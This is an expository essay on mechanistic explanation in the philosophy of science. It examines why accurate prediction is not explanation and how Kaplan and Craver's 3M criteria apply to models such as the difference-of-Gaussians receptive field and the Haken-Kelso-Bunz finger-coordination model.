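# When a model explains: mechanistic explanation, the 3M criteria, and real versus fictional components

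## What is a mechanistic explanation?

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing the system's parts, what those parts do, and how they work together. For example, a physiologist explains how the heart pumps blood by describing the four chambers that contract and relax, the four valves that keep blood from flowing backwards, and the timing that coordinates them to push blood steadily in one direction. Such explanations are common in textbooks of physiology, cell biology and neuroscience, but philosophers of science said little about them for most of the twentieth century. That changed in the 1990s with a movement now called "new mechanism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) traces the movement to programmes in the history and philosophy of science at Chicago and Pittsburgh, whose members wanted an account of explanation that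 fitted what biologists actually do.

### Phenomenon, component, activity, organisation

The *phenomenon* is the behaviour or capacity of the whole system that somebody wants to explain. It has to be specified first, because it determines what belongs to the mechanism. A heart pumps, but it also thumps and has a colour. An explanation of the pumping can ignore the colour, and the mechanism for the thump heard through a stethoscope would include different parts.

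*Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* makes the point with a piece of history. Galen, the ancient physician, thought the heart's job was to shunt clean blood past waste-carrying blood on its way to the lungs, and so he took the wall down the middle of the heart for a semipermeable filter. William Harvey, in the seventeenth century, thought of the heart as a pump, and could then work out what its muscles were for. Galen and Harvey had the same organ in front of them and came away with different lists of working parts. (Galen was also wrong about the wall.)

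A *component* is a part of the mechanism that contributes to the phenomenon, such as a valve or a chamber. An *activity* is what a component does, such as contracting, closing or releasing calcium. Some writers, including Kaiser in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, count activities as components too. Kaiser adds that a thing is a component only if it takes part in some activity at least once while the mechanism runs, though its role may be passive. Blood, for example, has a passive role in circulation because the chambers squeeze to move it.

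*Organisation* is the arrangement of components and activities in space and time, together with the ways they act on one another. Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, explains it by comparing the circulatory system with a glass of gin. He borrows four tests from the philosopher William Wimsatt. A property of a whole is a mere sum of its parts' properties if:

- it survives when the parts trade places;
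- adding or removing parts alters only its amount;
- it survives when someone takes the whole apart and puts it back together;
- the parts neither help nor hinder one another in ways that affect it.

The volume of the gin passes every test, however one stirs the gin, but the circulatory system fails them all. Hearts and kidneys can't be swapped, because kidneys can't pump and hearts can't filter. The heart has to sit between the right vessels and match them in size, and the stages of its beat have to come in order and at a suitable rate. Craver also points out that experimenters swap, remove and rearrange parts to find out what each part does.

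The components of a mechanism can themselves be mechanisms. The heart is a component of the circulatory system, and its chambers consist of muscle cells, which contract when filaments of two proteins, actin and myosin, slide past each other. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) say that an explanation need only go down to the parts and activities that researchers in its field regard as unproblematic for their purposes, which is where it "bottoms out". Molecular biologists normally stop at molecules, ions and chemical bonds, and rarely find a reason to go on to quantum physics.

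### Rival definitions

Philosophers spent about a decade trying to define a mechanism in one sentence. In 1996, in arguably the earliest attempt, Stuart Glennan described it as a complex system whose parts produce its behaviour by interacting according to "direct causal laws". Machamer and colleagues objected that biology seldom has such laws. For instance, no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. They also thought that the term "interactions" left out what the parts do. They defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up condition to a finishing one. In 2002 Glennan revised his definition, replacing the laws with generalisations that still hold when someone changes the system.

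Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), defined a mechanism as "a structure performing a function" by means of its parts, operations and organisation. They worried that a definition with a start and a finish encourages people to picture mechanisms as production lines, whereas a mechanism inside a larger one, such as a heart in a living body, responds continuously to what goes on around it.

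The heart is a mechanism under all of these definitions, which disagree only about unusual cases. If a mechanism must produce regular changes, a process that works just once has no mechanism. If it must perform a function, the greenhouse effect is a doubtful case, since it traps heat but not for any purpose. In 2017 Glennan proposed a "minimal" definition that drops both requirements. It requires only parts that act and interact, arranged in a way that accounts for the phenomenon, and many mechanists have since adopted it.

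Critics reply that such a minimal definition is close to trivial, but it still excludes a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mechanisms gives as examples correlations, the periodic table, the mere succession of Tuesday and Wednesday, and jigsaw puzzles, whose pieces have an arrangement but don't do anything. The minimal definition is enough for judging models because it identifies what a model could get right or wrong: parts, activities and organisation.

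### Two questions about one heart

A *constitutive* explanation accounts for what a whole does by what its organised parts do. For example, one explains how the heart pumps blood by describing its chambers, its valves and their timing. An *etiological* explanation accounts for something by the causes that came before it. One explains why people have hearts that pump by describing how a heart develops in the embryo, or how natural selection shaped the hearts of our ancestors. The philosopher Wesley Salmon drew this distinction in 1984. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) illustrates it with the kidney. One can explain how the kidney controls the concentration of the blood "from before", by development and evolution, or "from within", by its filtering units and looped tubes.

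An etiological explanation can be very short. Smoking explains a case of lung cancer even if the speaker doesn't know what smoke does to a cell. A constitutive explanation can't leave out the inner workings, because the questioner asked about them.

Confusing the two kinds has caused problems. The ideal gas law, *pV = nRT*, relates a gas's pressure *p*, volume *V* and temperature *T* to the amount of gas *n* (*R* is a constant). The law doesn't refer to molecules. James Woodward and Michael Rescorla have both argued that mechanists must therefore deny that it explains anything, which would be absurd because scientists often use it to explain things.

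Siegel and Craver answer by asking what the law is supposed to explain. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The gas law and the hair dryer together give a perfectly good etiological explanation of why it popped. But if the question is why gases expand when heated, the law only restates that fact more precisely. A constitutive explanation has to include the molecules, which move faster in a hotter gas and strike the walls harder.

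This seems right, but it defends only some mechanists. Salmon did deny that the gas law explains, because he thought causation required an unbroken chain of physical contacts, and the law leaves out the colliding molecules. The objection doesn't apply to Craver, Kaplan and Glennan, because they have replaced that account of causation with Woodward's own.

### Models and their targets

Scientists explain mechanisms by building models of them. A *model* is any representation of a system, such as a diagram, a set of equations, a paragraph of text, or a plastic replica. The *target* is the real system that the model represents. Bechtel and Abrahamsen give two reasons to distinguish model from target. Hearts pumped blood long before anyone could explain how, and people sometimes offer false mechanistic explanations, such as Galen's filter, that describe mechanisms not at work in nature.

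A model can also be incomplete without being false. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's own drawing of the heart shows the chambers, valves and path of the blood, but omits the pacemaker that sets the heartbeat's rhythm.

Philosophers disagree about whether "explanation" refers to the mechanism itself or to a representation of it. Salmon and Craver apply the word to the mechanism in the world, while Bechtel and Abrahamsen hold that a mechanism explains nothing until someone represents it. The disagreement makes little difference to judging a model, since either way one has to compare the model with its target.

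### What would have happened otherwise

Mechanists need an account of what it means for one thing to make a difference to another, and many have adopted Woodward's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) states it in terms of two variables, *C* and *E*, which are quantities or properties that can take at least two values. *C* causes *E* if and only if some possible *intervention* on *C* would change *E* or the probabilities of its values. An intervention is a clean experimental manipulation that changes *C* and affects *E*, if at all, only through *C*.

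A causal explanation of why *E* has the value *e* needs a true causal generalisation, *E = f(C)*, and the actual value of *C*, which together imply *e*. The generalisation must also give the value *E* would have had if *C* had been different. Woodward calls the questions we can answer with it "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

Physics supplies a tidy case. A long straight wire with electric charge spread evenly along it produces a field of strength

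*E = λ / (2πε₀r)*

at distance *r*, where *λ* is the charge per unit of length and *ε₀* is a constant. Double the charge and the field doubles; move twice as far away and it halves. One can derive the formula from Coulomb's law, the basic law of electrical force, together with the shape of the wire, and the same method yields the field for a wire bent into a loop. Nothing follows from changing the wire's colour, so colour has no place in the explanation. Salmon had a memorable example of the same fault: a man who "explains" his failure to become pregnant by the birth control pills he has been taking. Without the pills he would still not be pregnant.

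The same reasoning applies to the heart. If a surgeon could prop open the valve between the heart and the aorta, and change nothing else, blood would run back into the heart after each beat and less of it would reach the body. Dyeing the valve blue wouldn't affect blood flow. An explanation of pumping should therefore include the closing of the valve but not its colour.

On Woodward's account, a generalisation can explain without holding everywhere. Hooke's law, *F = −kX*, gives the force *F* with which a spring of stiffness *k* pulls back when stretched by a length *X*. The law fails if the spring is stretched too far, but within its range it gives correct answers about what would happen if the spring were stretched by different amounts, and that is enough for it to explain. This suits biology, where almost every generalisation has limits.

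Machamer and colleagues, however, did without a general theory of causation, and preferred to describe mechanisms with specific verbs such as "bind", "push" and "repel". Woodward's account concerns causes and effects, but most mechanists deny that a part causes what the whole does. For example, the squeezing of the heart's chambers is part of its pumping, not an earlier event that sets it off. Craver has extended the idea of intervention to cover this relation between part and whole, which he calls *constitutive relevance*.

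### Explanation as derivation from laws

The mechanists were reacting against the view that to explain something is to derive it from laws of nature. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave this view its classic form. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops briefly before it climbs, because the glass warms and expands first, and then the mercury warms and expands more. Hempel and Oppenheim analysed this explanation as an argument. Its premises state particular conditions (a glass tube, some mercury, hot water) and general laws (how glass and mercury expand, how slowly glass conducts heat), and its conclusion describes the event. The premises must be true and testable, the conclusion must follow logically from them, and the derivation must need the laws. On this view, a prediction has the same form as an explanation,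 but is produced before the event rather than after it. Critics found arguments that met these requirements but explained nothing. For example, one can derive a coming storm from a falling barometer and a reliable regularity, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm, since both depend on air pressure. Biologists also rarely talk about laws. When Bechtel and Abrahamsen searched the titles of journal articles, they found 302 with both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", and none with both "law" and "protein synthesis".

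### Same behaviour, different models

If predicting and explaining come apart, then success at prediction can't settle whether a model explains. Imagine two research groups that both model the pressure in the aorta over the course of a heartbeat. One group fits a curve to the recordings, a sum of sine waves with a dozen adjustable numbers. The other writes equations for a chamber that contracts, a valve that opens one way and an artery with elastic walls. Both match the recordings from healthy hearts equally well. Now ask what would happen if the valve leaked. The chamber-and-valve group can alter one term and work out an answer. The curve has no term for a valve, and its makers would have to find a patient with a leak and fit the numbers again. (Philosophers call a model like the curve, which captures a system's behaviour and nothing of its inner workings, a *phenomenal model*.)

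A model with parts isn't necessarily a mechanistic explanation either. A third group might derive the same pressures from equations for a rotor that spins behind a shutter, and could answer many what-if questions about rotors and shutters, though no heart contains either. Kaplan and Craver's 3M criteria would rule out the rotor because they require the parts and dependencies in a model to correspond to real ones in the mechanism. Applying the criteria takes evidence beyond the pressure recordings, since all three models fit those.

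## Why is an accurate prediction not yet an explanation?

A sum of sine waves can match the pressure in a healthy aorta to any desired accuracy without showing how the heart works. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) generalizes from such cases, arguing that how well a model fits a phenomenon and how well it explains that phenomenon "can and do vary independently of one another".

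He begins by defining when a model fits a system that turns inputs into outputs. A model of such a system is a procedure that also turns inputs into outputs, and it can be an equation, a computer program or a physical machine. It is *phenomenally adequate* if its inputs, its outputs and the relations between them match the system's closely enough for the modeller's purposes. What happens between input and output doesn't matter. A noughts-and-crosses machine built from Tinkertoys could pass this test by never losing a game, though its gears have nothing to do with how people play.

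### Three accurate models

The second-century astronomer Ptolemy modelled the Earth as stationary and each planet as moving on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle, the deferent. When a planet moves backwards on the epicycle faster than the epicycle moves forwards, it appears from Earth to reverse course, as Mars does for some weeks about every two years. Astronomers used this model to predict the planets' positions for over a thousand years. But a model with enough circles can fit almost any smooth, repeating path, so a good fit is poor evidence that the circles exist.

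Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found his formula in 1885 by looking for a pattern in a few measured numbers. Glowing hydrogen gives off visible light at only certain wavelengths, and Balmer's formula yields them:

*λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)*

Here *λ* is the wavelength in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) and *n* is a whole number greater than 2. For *n* = 3, the fraction is 9/5 and the wavelength is 6562 ångströms, hydrogen's bright red line. For *n* = 4, the wavelength is 4861 ångströms, a blue-green line. Both agree with measurement to within about an ångström, but the formula doesn't explain why hydrogen emits these colours and no others.

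Snell's law gives the angle at which light bends when it passes from one material into another:

*n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂*

*θ₁* and *θ₂* are the angles between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface, and *n₁* and *n₂* are numbers measured for each material, about 1 for air and 1.5 for ordinary glass. Someone who doesn't know why light bends can still calculate that a beam passing from air into glass at 30 degrees continues at about 19.5 degrees.

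Craver uses all three as examples of prediction without explanation, but they fall short in different ways. Ptolemy's circles correspond to nothing, so there is nothing for anybody to change. The angle of a beam, by contrast, is easy to change, and changing it really does alter the path of the light. Snell's law can therefore help explain why a spot of light moved across the wall when somebody tilted the glass. It doesn't explain why light bends in glass at all. (Light travels more slowly there, so the side of a slanting beam that enters first falls behind and the beam swings round.)

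These examples also support only half of the claim that fit and explanation vary independently, since they show only that a model can fit well without explaining. Copernicus's model may be an example of the other half, a model that explains despite a poor fit. Its predictions were on the whole no better than Ptolemy's, but it correctly attributed Mars's reversals to the Earth overtaking it. However, Craver also requires a mechanistic explanation to account *fully* for its phenomenon, including the conditions that prevent or alter it. By that standard, a poor fit counts against an explanation and Copernicus had only part of one, so we can conclude only that a good fit isn't enough to explain a phenomenon.

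### The argument from control

Craver concedes that historical examples can't refute someone who insists that Ptolemy explained the motions of the planets, because they show how scientists use the word "explain", not how they should use it. He defends the distinction on practical grounds. A model of the underlying mechanism lets people answer more what-if questions, and so gives them more control over the phenomenon. In particular, they can work out when the relations in a phenomenal model would change or break down.

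Balmer's formula accurately predicts the wavelength of hydrogen's red line, but it has no term for the nucleus, so it can't be used to work out how the line would change if the nucleus had twice the charge and still held a single electron. According to the quantum theory of the atom, an electron emits the light when it drops from one energy level to another. The 4 in the formula is the square of 2, the number of the level where the electron lands. The energies are proportional to the square of the nuclear charge, so doubling the charge should cut the wavelength to a quarter, about 1640 ångströms. Helium that has lost one of its two electrons does emit ultraviolet light at that wavelength.

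Craver cites experiments by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, who holds that chimpanzees learn which events follow which but don't think about hidden causes. In one experiment, chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. Povinelli then put a trap in the floor of the tube, to one side of the peanut. Only three of seven animals learned to insert the stick at the end farthest from the peanut, which pushes the peanut away from the trap. When he turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept inserting the stick at the far end. Craver takes this to show what life is like without mechanistic models. This is weak support, because although the animals may not have understood the trap, their habit still got them the peanut. The four that never learned the rule are better evidence for his view.

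### A difference in kind or in degree?

The argument from control seems to support only a difference in degree between phenomenal and mechanistic models. Craver grants that people can answer some what-if questions with a phenomenal model, and says they can answer more with a mechanistic one. He also places all these models on a single scale, with ideally complete descriptions of a mechanism at the top, sketches with gaps lower down, and phenomenal models at the bottom as "complete black boxes". Later in the paper he calls phenomenal models shallow explanations at best, which is hard to reconcile with his view that they don't explain.

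Counting the questions we can answer with each model won't always favour the mechanistic one, either. Suppose the makers of the sine-wave curve spend years refitting it to people of every age, weight and pulse rate, while the group studying the chamber and valve never gets beyond a crude model of one resting adult. We could then answer far more questions with the curve.

But none of those answers would be about a valve. If the curve's makers added a term for a leaking valve and fitted it to patients who have one, they would be representing a part of the heart and the difference it makes, so their model would no longer be purely phenomenal. There is therefore a difference in kind, because even a crude model of the mechanism can be used to answer at least one question about a change to the parts, while a purely phenomenal model can't be used to answer any. Beyond that, the differences are a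 matter of degree, which may be why Woodward (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, can treat explanations as more or less mechanistic according to how they combine facts about what makes a difference with facts about where and when things happen.

### The objection from the gas law

If a model must describe a mechanism to explain anything, a great deal of ordinary science seems to explain nothing. Woodward (2014), in *Explanation in Neurobiology*, which came out as a book chapter in 2017, and Michael Rescorla, in a paper of 2018, both press this objection. Siegel and Craver set it out roughly as follows:

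1. Mechanists hold that a model explains a phenomenon only if it describes the mechanism for that phenomenon.
2. A law such as the ideal gas law, *pV = nRT*, describes a regularity and not the mechanism behind it.
3. Therefore mechanists must hold that the gas law explains nothing, and that nobody can explain why a balloon swelled by citing the law and a rise in temperature.

People give such explanations all the time, so if the argument is sound, the mechanists have a bad theory. On Woodward's account in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), the gas law does explain, because it stays true when somebody heats the gas.

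Siegel and Craver reject the first premise. In their view, a mechanist should require a model to describe either an earlier cause of the phenomenon, for an etiological explanation, or a relevant feature of the mechanism underlying it, for a constitutive one.

The gas law can form part of an etiological explanation of why Anna's balloon popped when she heated it with a hair dryer. At roughly constant pressure, the volume of the gas grows in proportion to its absolute temperature, so heating it from 20°C to 80°C (293 to 353 kelvin) expands the balloon by a fifth. If the rubber gives way at 15 per cent expansion, the balloon pops, but it would have survived if Anna had stopped at 60°C. Both results follow from the law and the strength of the rubber. The law still can't explain why gases expand when heated, since it only restates that they do.

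Some regularities can't do even this much. Siegel and Craver borrow an example from Wesley Salmon, in which a child asks why the waves are creeping towards her sandcastle and is told that tides regularly come in and go out. Low tide doesn't cause high tide, so if someone could prevent low tide without disturbing the Moon or anything else, high tide would still arrive on time. Mechanists and Woodward can agree that the tide rule explains neither tide, and that the gas law accounts for what heating does.

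### Which mechanists escape

The reply is fair to Craver's earlier work. A footnote in the 2006 paper limits its scope to constitutive explanation, and Craver later adds that "perhaps not all explanations are mechanistic". But he also wrote, without qualification, that models "are explanatory when they describe mechanisms", so the misreading is understandable.

It doesn't protect every mechanist, though. Siegel and Craver name Peter Machamer and Jim Bogen, along with Salmon, as possibly better targets for the objection. They also report Glennan's suggestion that the real contrast is between explaining an event (the balloon popped) and explaining a regularity (gases expand when heated). They keep their own version of the contrast because a regularity, such as the kidney's control of the blood, can have both kinds of explanation.

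Woodward has a partial answer, which Siegel and Craver record in a note. He suggested to them that facts about the mechanism are conditions that must hold for the generalisation to be true. For the gas law, the molecules must be small compared with the gaps between them and must hardly attract one another. If this is right, Woodward can bring mechanisms into his theory without adding a separate kind of explanation. Siegel and Craver accept the point but reply that such conditions far outnumber the parts of the mechanism. Anna's balloon must also be free of pinholes, but the absence of pinholes is not part of how a gas expands. Their reply seems good, because a list of everything the law needs wouldn't single out the moving molecules. We would still need an account of what makes a condition part of the mechanism.

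### Bayesian models of perception

Rescorla's main examples come from the psychology of perception, where they make more trouble for the reply. A *Bayesian* model treats perception as a calculation with probabilities. To estimate the speed *v* of a moving object from an image *I*, the visual system is supposed to combine a *prior*, which is how probable each speed was beforehand, with a *likelihood*, which is how probable the image would be at each speed:

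*p(v | I) ∝ p(I | v) × p(v)*

The result on the left is the *posterior*, the probability of each speed given the image. Rescorla (2025), in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, describes a model of this kind by Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, in which the prior favours slow speeds because most things move slowly. In a simplified version, both the prior and the likelihood are bell curves, and the prior centres on zero. If the image alone suggests a speed *m*, the best estimate is

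*m × P / (P + L)*

where *P* is the variance (the spread) of the prior and *L* that of the likelihood. Let *m* be 10 degrees per second and *P* be 16. A sharp image with *L* = 4 gives an estimate of 8. A faint one with *L* = 16 gives 5. People do see faint, low-contrast patterns as slower than bold ones, and the same model accounts for several other illusions of motion.

One can also ask what would happen if the prior were different. Adams, Graf and Ernst tested something close to this in 2004. People normally assume that light comes from above, so they see a disc that is brighter at the top as a bump. After subjects saw and touched objects in a way that suggested a different direction of light, they soon began to see shapes differently. Rescorla concluded in 2018 that these models explain what people perceive, although he called them "highly non-mechanistic".

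Siegel and Craver answer as they did about the gas. If the question is why John sees a green circle, the Bayesian model gives good etiological information about the light that reached his eye and the experience that shaped his priors. If the question is why the visual system roughly follows Bayes' rule, they hold that the model only redescribes what needs explaining, and that an answer would have to describe the brain. They mention proposals that sensory neurons store priors in their "tuning", the pattern of stimuli each neuron responds to most, but wonder in passing whether "tuning" might itself be an empty label.

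But this answer leaves out a difference between the gas law and the Bayesian model. Pressure, volume and temperature are properties of the whole gas, whereas a prior and a posterior, if they exist, are states inside the perceiver that come between the light and the percept. Kaplan and Craver define a phenomenal model as one that leaves out the relevant *internal* causal structure, and a Bayesian model that is true of those states includes some of it. Siegel and Craver discuss one of Woodward's examples, a network model of how people recall a whole memory from a fragment. They say it gives a constitutive explanation, however incomplete, if its organisation matches the brain's. They should say the same of a Bayesian model whose priors are real.

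The dispute is about whether the priors are real, and the answer may vary from model to model. Jones and Love (2011) complain that much Bayesian research tries to explain behaviour from principles of rationality alone, setting aside psychological and neural processes. Such models are phenomenal by any definition. Rescorla defends a realist reading of the more successful Bayesian models, citing how people's estimates shift. In a study by Petzschner and Glasauer, people travelled a distance in virtual reality and then tried to reproduce it. Their attempts drifted towards the average distance for that session, even though they had no feedback after a few practice trials, as one would expect if they stored a prior and kept updating it.

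The philosopher Ned Block objects that a system could behave as if it had priors without having any. For example, when a pea plant's roots are divided between two pots with the same average nutrients, it grows more roots in the steadier pot if nutrients are plentiful and in the more variable pot if they are scarce. A sensible gambler would behave the same way, but peas have no nervous system. Rescorla replies that nobody has a detailed Bayesian model of peas successful enough to justify believing it, and that Block hasn't produced a rival model of human perception.

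Both replies are reasonable, but the argument still infers that a model's parts are real from the model's success, and Ptolemy's astronomy was successful for a long time even though its parts were not real. The evidence from changed priors is stronger than a good fit to fixed data, because the model has to predict how the estimates will move. But the experimenters changed what people saw, felt or did, and only inferred that this changed a prior. Direct evidence would have to come from the brain. Neuroscientists have proposed that groups of neurons encode probabilities in their firing rates or by producing random samples, but according to Rescorla no proposal is yet well confirmed.

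## What do the 3M criteria require of a model?

A Bayesian model of perception shows something about the inside of a perceiver only if its priors are real. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this kind of demand into a general requirement, which they called "model-to-mechanism mapping", or 3M. They state it for explanatory models in cognitive and systems neuroscience, and it has two clauses:

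- **(a)** The model's variables correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism that produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon.
- **(b)** The dependencies that the model posits among these variables, which may be mathematical, correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components.

Kaplan (2011) wrote in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience* that computational models explain a phenomenon "to the extent that" they describe the mechanisms responsible for it, which makes the requirement a matter of degree.

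### Why there are two clauses

When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the tap stretches the thigh muscle by some amount *x*. A sensory neuron responds by firing at a rate *s*. It excites a motor neuron in the spinal cord, which fires at a rate *m* and makes the muscle contract with a force *c*. Suppose that in convenient units the real relations are

*s = 2x*,  *m = s/2*,  *c = 3m*

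and that somebody proposes these instead:

*m = x*,  *s = 2m*,  *c = 3m*

In the second model, the stretch excites the motor neuron directly, and the motor neuron excites the sensory one. Every variable stands for something real, so the model meets clause (a). For a stretch of 10, both models give *s* = 20, *m* = 10 and *c* = 30, and we couldn't tell them apart using firing rates from healthy legs. But if a surgeon cuts the sensory nerve, *s* drops to zero. The first model then predicts that the kick disappears, as it does in real patients. The second predicts that the leg kicks as hard as before, so it fails clause (b).

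The same correct equations could instead describe a hollow nerve, with *s* as the pressure of the fluid inside it and *m* as the opening of a valve, roughly as Descartes pictured the nervous system. This model correctly predicts the effect of the surgeon's cut, since a severed pipe delivers no pressure. It fails to predict the effect of a local anaesthetic, which stops nerve impulses without blocking any pipe. The model has the right pattern of dependencies, but its valves don't exist, so it fails clause (a). Strictly, it also fails clause (b), because a relation between two fictional things can't be a causal relation among components. A model can therefore meet (a) without (b), but it can meet (b) without (a) only in the loose sense that its dependencies have the right pattern.

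### How much of the model has to map?

Clause (a) refers to "the variables" but doesn't specify how many of them need a counterpart. It can be read in at least three ways.

On the strictest reading of the 3M criteria, a single variable that corresponds to nothing in the mechanism disqualifies the whole model. Very few working models would meet this standard. For example, a modeller of the knee jerk might add a random term to stand for everything else that affects the motor neuron, and no single part of the spinal cord corresponds to that term. On the most lenient reading, a model passes if some of its variables and dependencies map onto the mechanism. On the third reading, mapping comes in degrees, and a model explains more as more of it maps.

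Kaplan and Craver seem to combine the second and third. In their abstract they say that a model explains "only if there is a plausible mapping" between elements of the model and elements of the mechanism, but they don't say that every element must map. Kaplan's phrase "to the extent that" implies that, beyond this minimum, a model explains more as more of it maps onto the mechanism. This also fits Craver's earlier scale, which runs from black boxes through sketches to complete descriptions.

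The two clauses concern only whether everything in the model has a counterpart in the mechanism, not whether everything in the mechanism has a counterpart in the model. A model with two variables could therefore meet even the strict reading when the mechanism has two hundred parts. Critics who charge that 3M demands ever more detail are thinking of how much of the mechanism the model covers, which becomes relevant with the idea that more mapping makes a better explanation.

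The phrase "only if" makes 3M a necessary condition. Kaplan and Craver also write that satisfying the constraint gives a model explanatory force, so they treat it as sufficient for *some* force, though hardly for a complete explanation. Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, takes them to claim that all explanations in neuroscience appeal to mechanisms. Their wording encourages this reading, but Craver has limited his own claims to constitutive explanation. 3M is most defensible with the same limit, under which a model explains how a system does something only if at least part of the model maps onto the mechanism that does it.

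### The difference of Gaussians

Kaplan and Craver test the requirement on a formula from the study of vision. Retinal ganglion cells are the neurons whose fibres make up the optic nerve. Each has a *receptive field*, the region in which light affects its firing. In 1953 Stephen Kuffler reported that in cats these fields have two zones. In some cells, light in a small central disc raises the firing rate and light in the surrounding ring lowers it. Other cells do the reverse.

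In 1965 Robert Rodieck described this arrangement as one bell curve (a Gaussian) minus a wider one. In a common notation,

*D(r) = (P / 2πp²) e^(−r²/2p²) − (Q / 2πq²) e^(−r²/2q²)*

Here *D(r)* is the weight that light carries at a distance *r* from the middle of the field. *P* and *p* are the strength and width of the centre, and *Q* and *q* those of the surround. To calculate the cell's response, one multiplies the light at each point by its weight and adds up the results. For a spot of brightness 1 and radius *R* in the middle of the field, the sum comes to

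*P(1 − e^(−R²/2p²)) − Q(1 − e^(−R²/2q²))*

With *P* = 1, *Q* = 0.8, *p* = 1 and *q* = 3, the response rises to about 0.73 as the spot grows to a radius of 2.3, then falls towards 0.2 as light fills the whole field. Real ganglion cells behave much like this, responding far more to a spot that just fills the centre than to a bright blank wall. Researchers have also fitted the formula to responses to moving bars and striped patterns, and to the responses of relay cells in the thalamus, which receive the retina's signals.

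Kaplan nevertheless counts it as a description. The four adjustable numbers give the shape of the receptive field, which is what needs explaining. The second bell curve represents inhibition only in the sense that light in the ring lowers the firing rate, which Kuffler already knew. Nothing in the formula stands for a cell or a synapse that does the lowering. Rodieck also had a mathematical reason to choose bell curves, since they let him work out the response to a moving bar exactly.

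The circuit that the formula leaves out is fairly well known. Photoreceptors pass signals to bipolar cells, which excite ganglion cells. Horizontal cells collect signals from photoreceptors over a wide area and inhibit the photoreceptors in the middle. Amacrine cells provide further inhibition in the next layer. The formula would meet both clauses unchanged if experiments showed that *p* matches the spread of the bipolar cells that feed a ganglion cell, that *q* matches the area over which the horizontal cells collect signals, and that silencing the horizontal cells lowers *Q* but not *P*. If amacrine cells supplied part of the surround, *Q* would represent the sum of two contributions and so map onto the circuit more coarsely.

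In 2000 Gaute Einevoll and Paul Heggelund took a similar step for the thalamus. They built a model in which ganglion cells excite a relay cell directly and inhibit it through local interneurons, and used it to account for how a relay cell's response to flashed spots differs from that of the ganglion cells that provide its input.

Knowing the circuit also helps predict where the formula will fail. Suppose half of the receptive field brightens and the other half darkens by the same amount. The weights are the same on both sides, so the sum doesn't change and the formula predicts no response. But Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, note that ganglion cells often respond to spatial patterns that leave the overall illumination unchanged. Modellers usually account for this by dividing the field into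 subunits and combining their signals nonlinearly. The dark half can't cancel the bright one if the subunits are bipolar cells that each pass on increases in light better than decreases, an asymmetry that Rodieck's formula can't represent.

The formula may still help explain other phenomena. Serban (2014), in *Towards Explanatory Pluralism in Cognitive Science*, discusses it among non-mechanistic models and argues against holding all scientific models to a single standard. One can accept much of this pluralism and keep 3M, because whether a model meets the criteria depends on which phenomenon it is meant to explain. As a model of one ganglion cell's receptive field, the formula is phenomenal. But if the question is why edges look sharper to people than they are, ganglion cells are real components of the mechanism, and *D(r)* can represent how they weight light. The formula could then be part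 of a mechanistic model of how people see edges.

### Two moving fingers

Kaplan and Craver also discuss a model of coordinated movement. People can wag their two index fingers rhythmically in two stable ways. In the *in-phase* pattern, both fingers point inward together and then outward together. In the *anti-phase* pattern, they move in parallel, like windscreen wipers. If people start in anti-phase and speed up, their fingers eventually switch to the in-phase pattern. People who start in phase stay in phase as they speed up.

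Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published a model of this in 1985. Its main variable is the relative phase *φ*, the angle by which one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 for in-phase movement and *π* (180 degrees) for anti-phase. Haken, Kelso and Bunz treated *φ* as if it rolled downhill on a landscape

*V(φ) = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ*

where *a* and *b* are positive. The rate at which *φ* changes is minus the slope of the landscape:

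*dφ/dt = −dV/dφ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ*

Both sines are zero at *φ* = 0 and at *φ* = *π*, so either pattern persists if nothing disturbs it. To find out whether the anti-phase pattern survives a disturbance, let *φ = π + ε*, where *ε* is a small error. Then sin *φ* is about −*ε* and sin 2*φ* is about 2*ε*, which gives

*dε/dt = (a − 4b) ε*

When 4*b* is greater than *a*, the bracket is negative and the error dies away. The anti-phase pattern becomes unstable when *b/a* falls below 1/4, because the error then grows and the fingers leave the pattern. The same calculation near *φ* = 0 gives *dε/dt = −(a + 4b) ε*, which is negative for any positive *a* and *b*, so the in-phase pattern is always stable.

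In experiments, *b/a* depends on the tempo. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, describes it as the inverse of the frequency at which the fingers move. Speeding up lowers *b/a* until the valley at *π* flattens out and *φ* rolls to 0. Slowing down brings that valley back, but *φ* is already in the valley at 0 and stays there, so it switches only from *π* to 0.

The equation also led to a less obvious prediction, that fingers nudged out of anti-phase just before the switch should take much longer to recover. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, a small error shrinks at a rate of 3, but with *b* = 0.3 it shrinks at a rate of only 0.2. Lamb and Chemero (2014) report in *Structure and Application of Dynamical Models in Cognitive Science* that experimenters have observed both the slower recovery and the one-way switch.

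According to Zednik, *φ* and *b/a* refer to observable features of the coordination itself, not to the nerves, muscles or joints that produce it. The form of *V* supports this reading, because it can be derived from the behaviour alone. Exchanging the two fingers turns *φ* into −*φ* and should make no difference, so *V* contains only cosines. The cos 2*φ* term gives equally deep valleys at 0 and *π*, and the cos *φ* term makes the one at *π* shallower, so that it can disappear.

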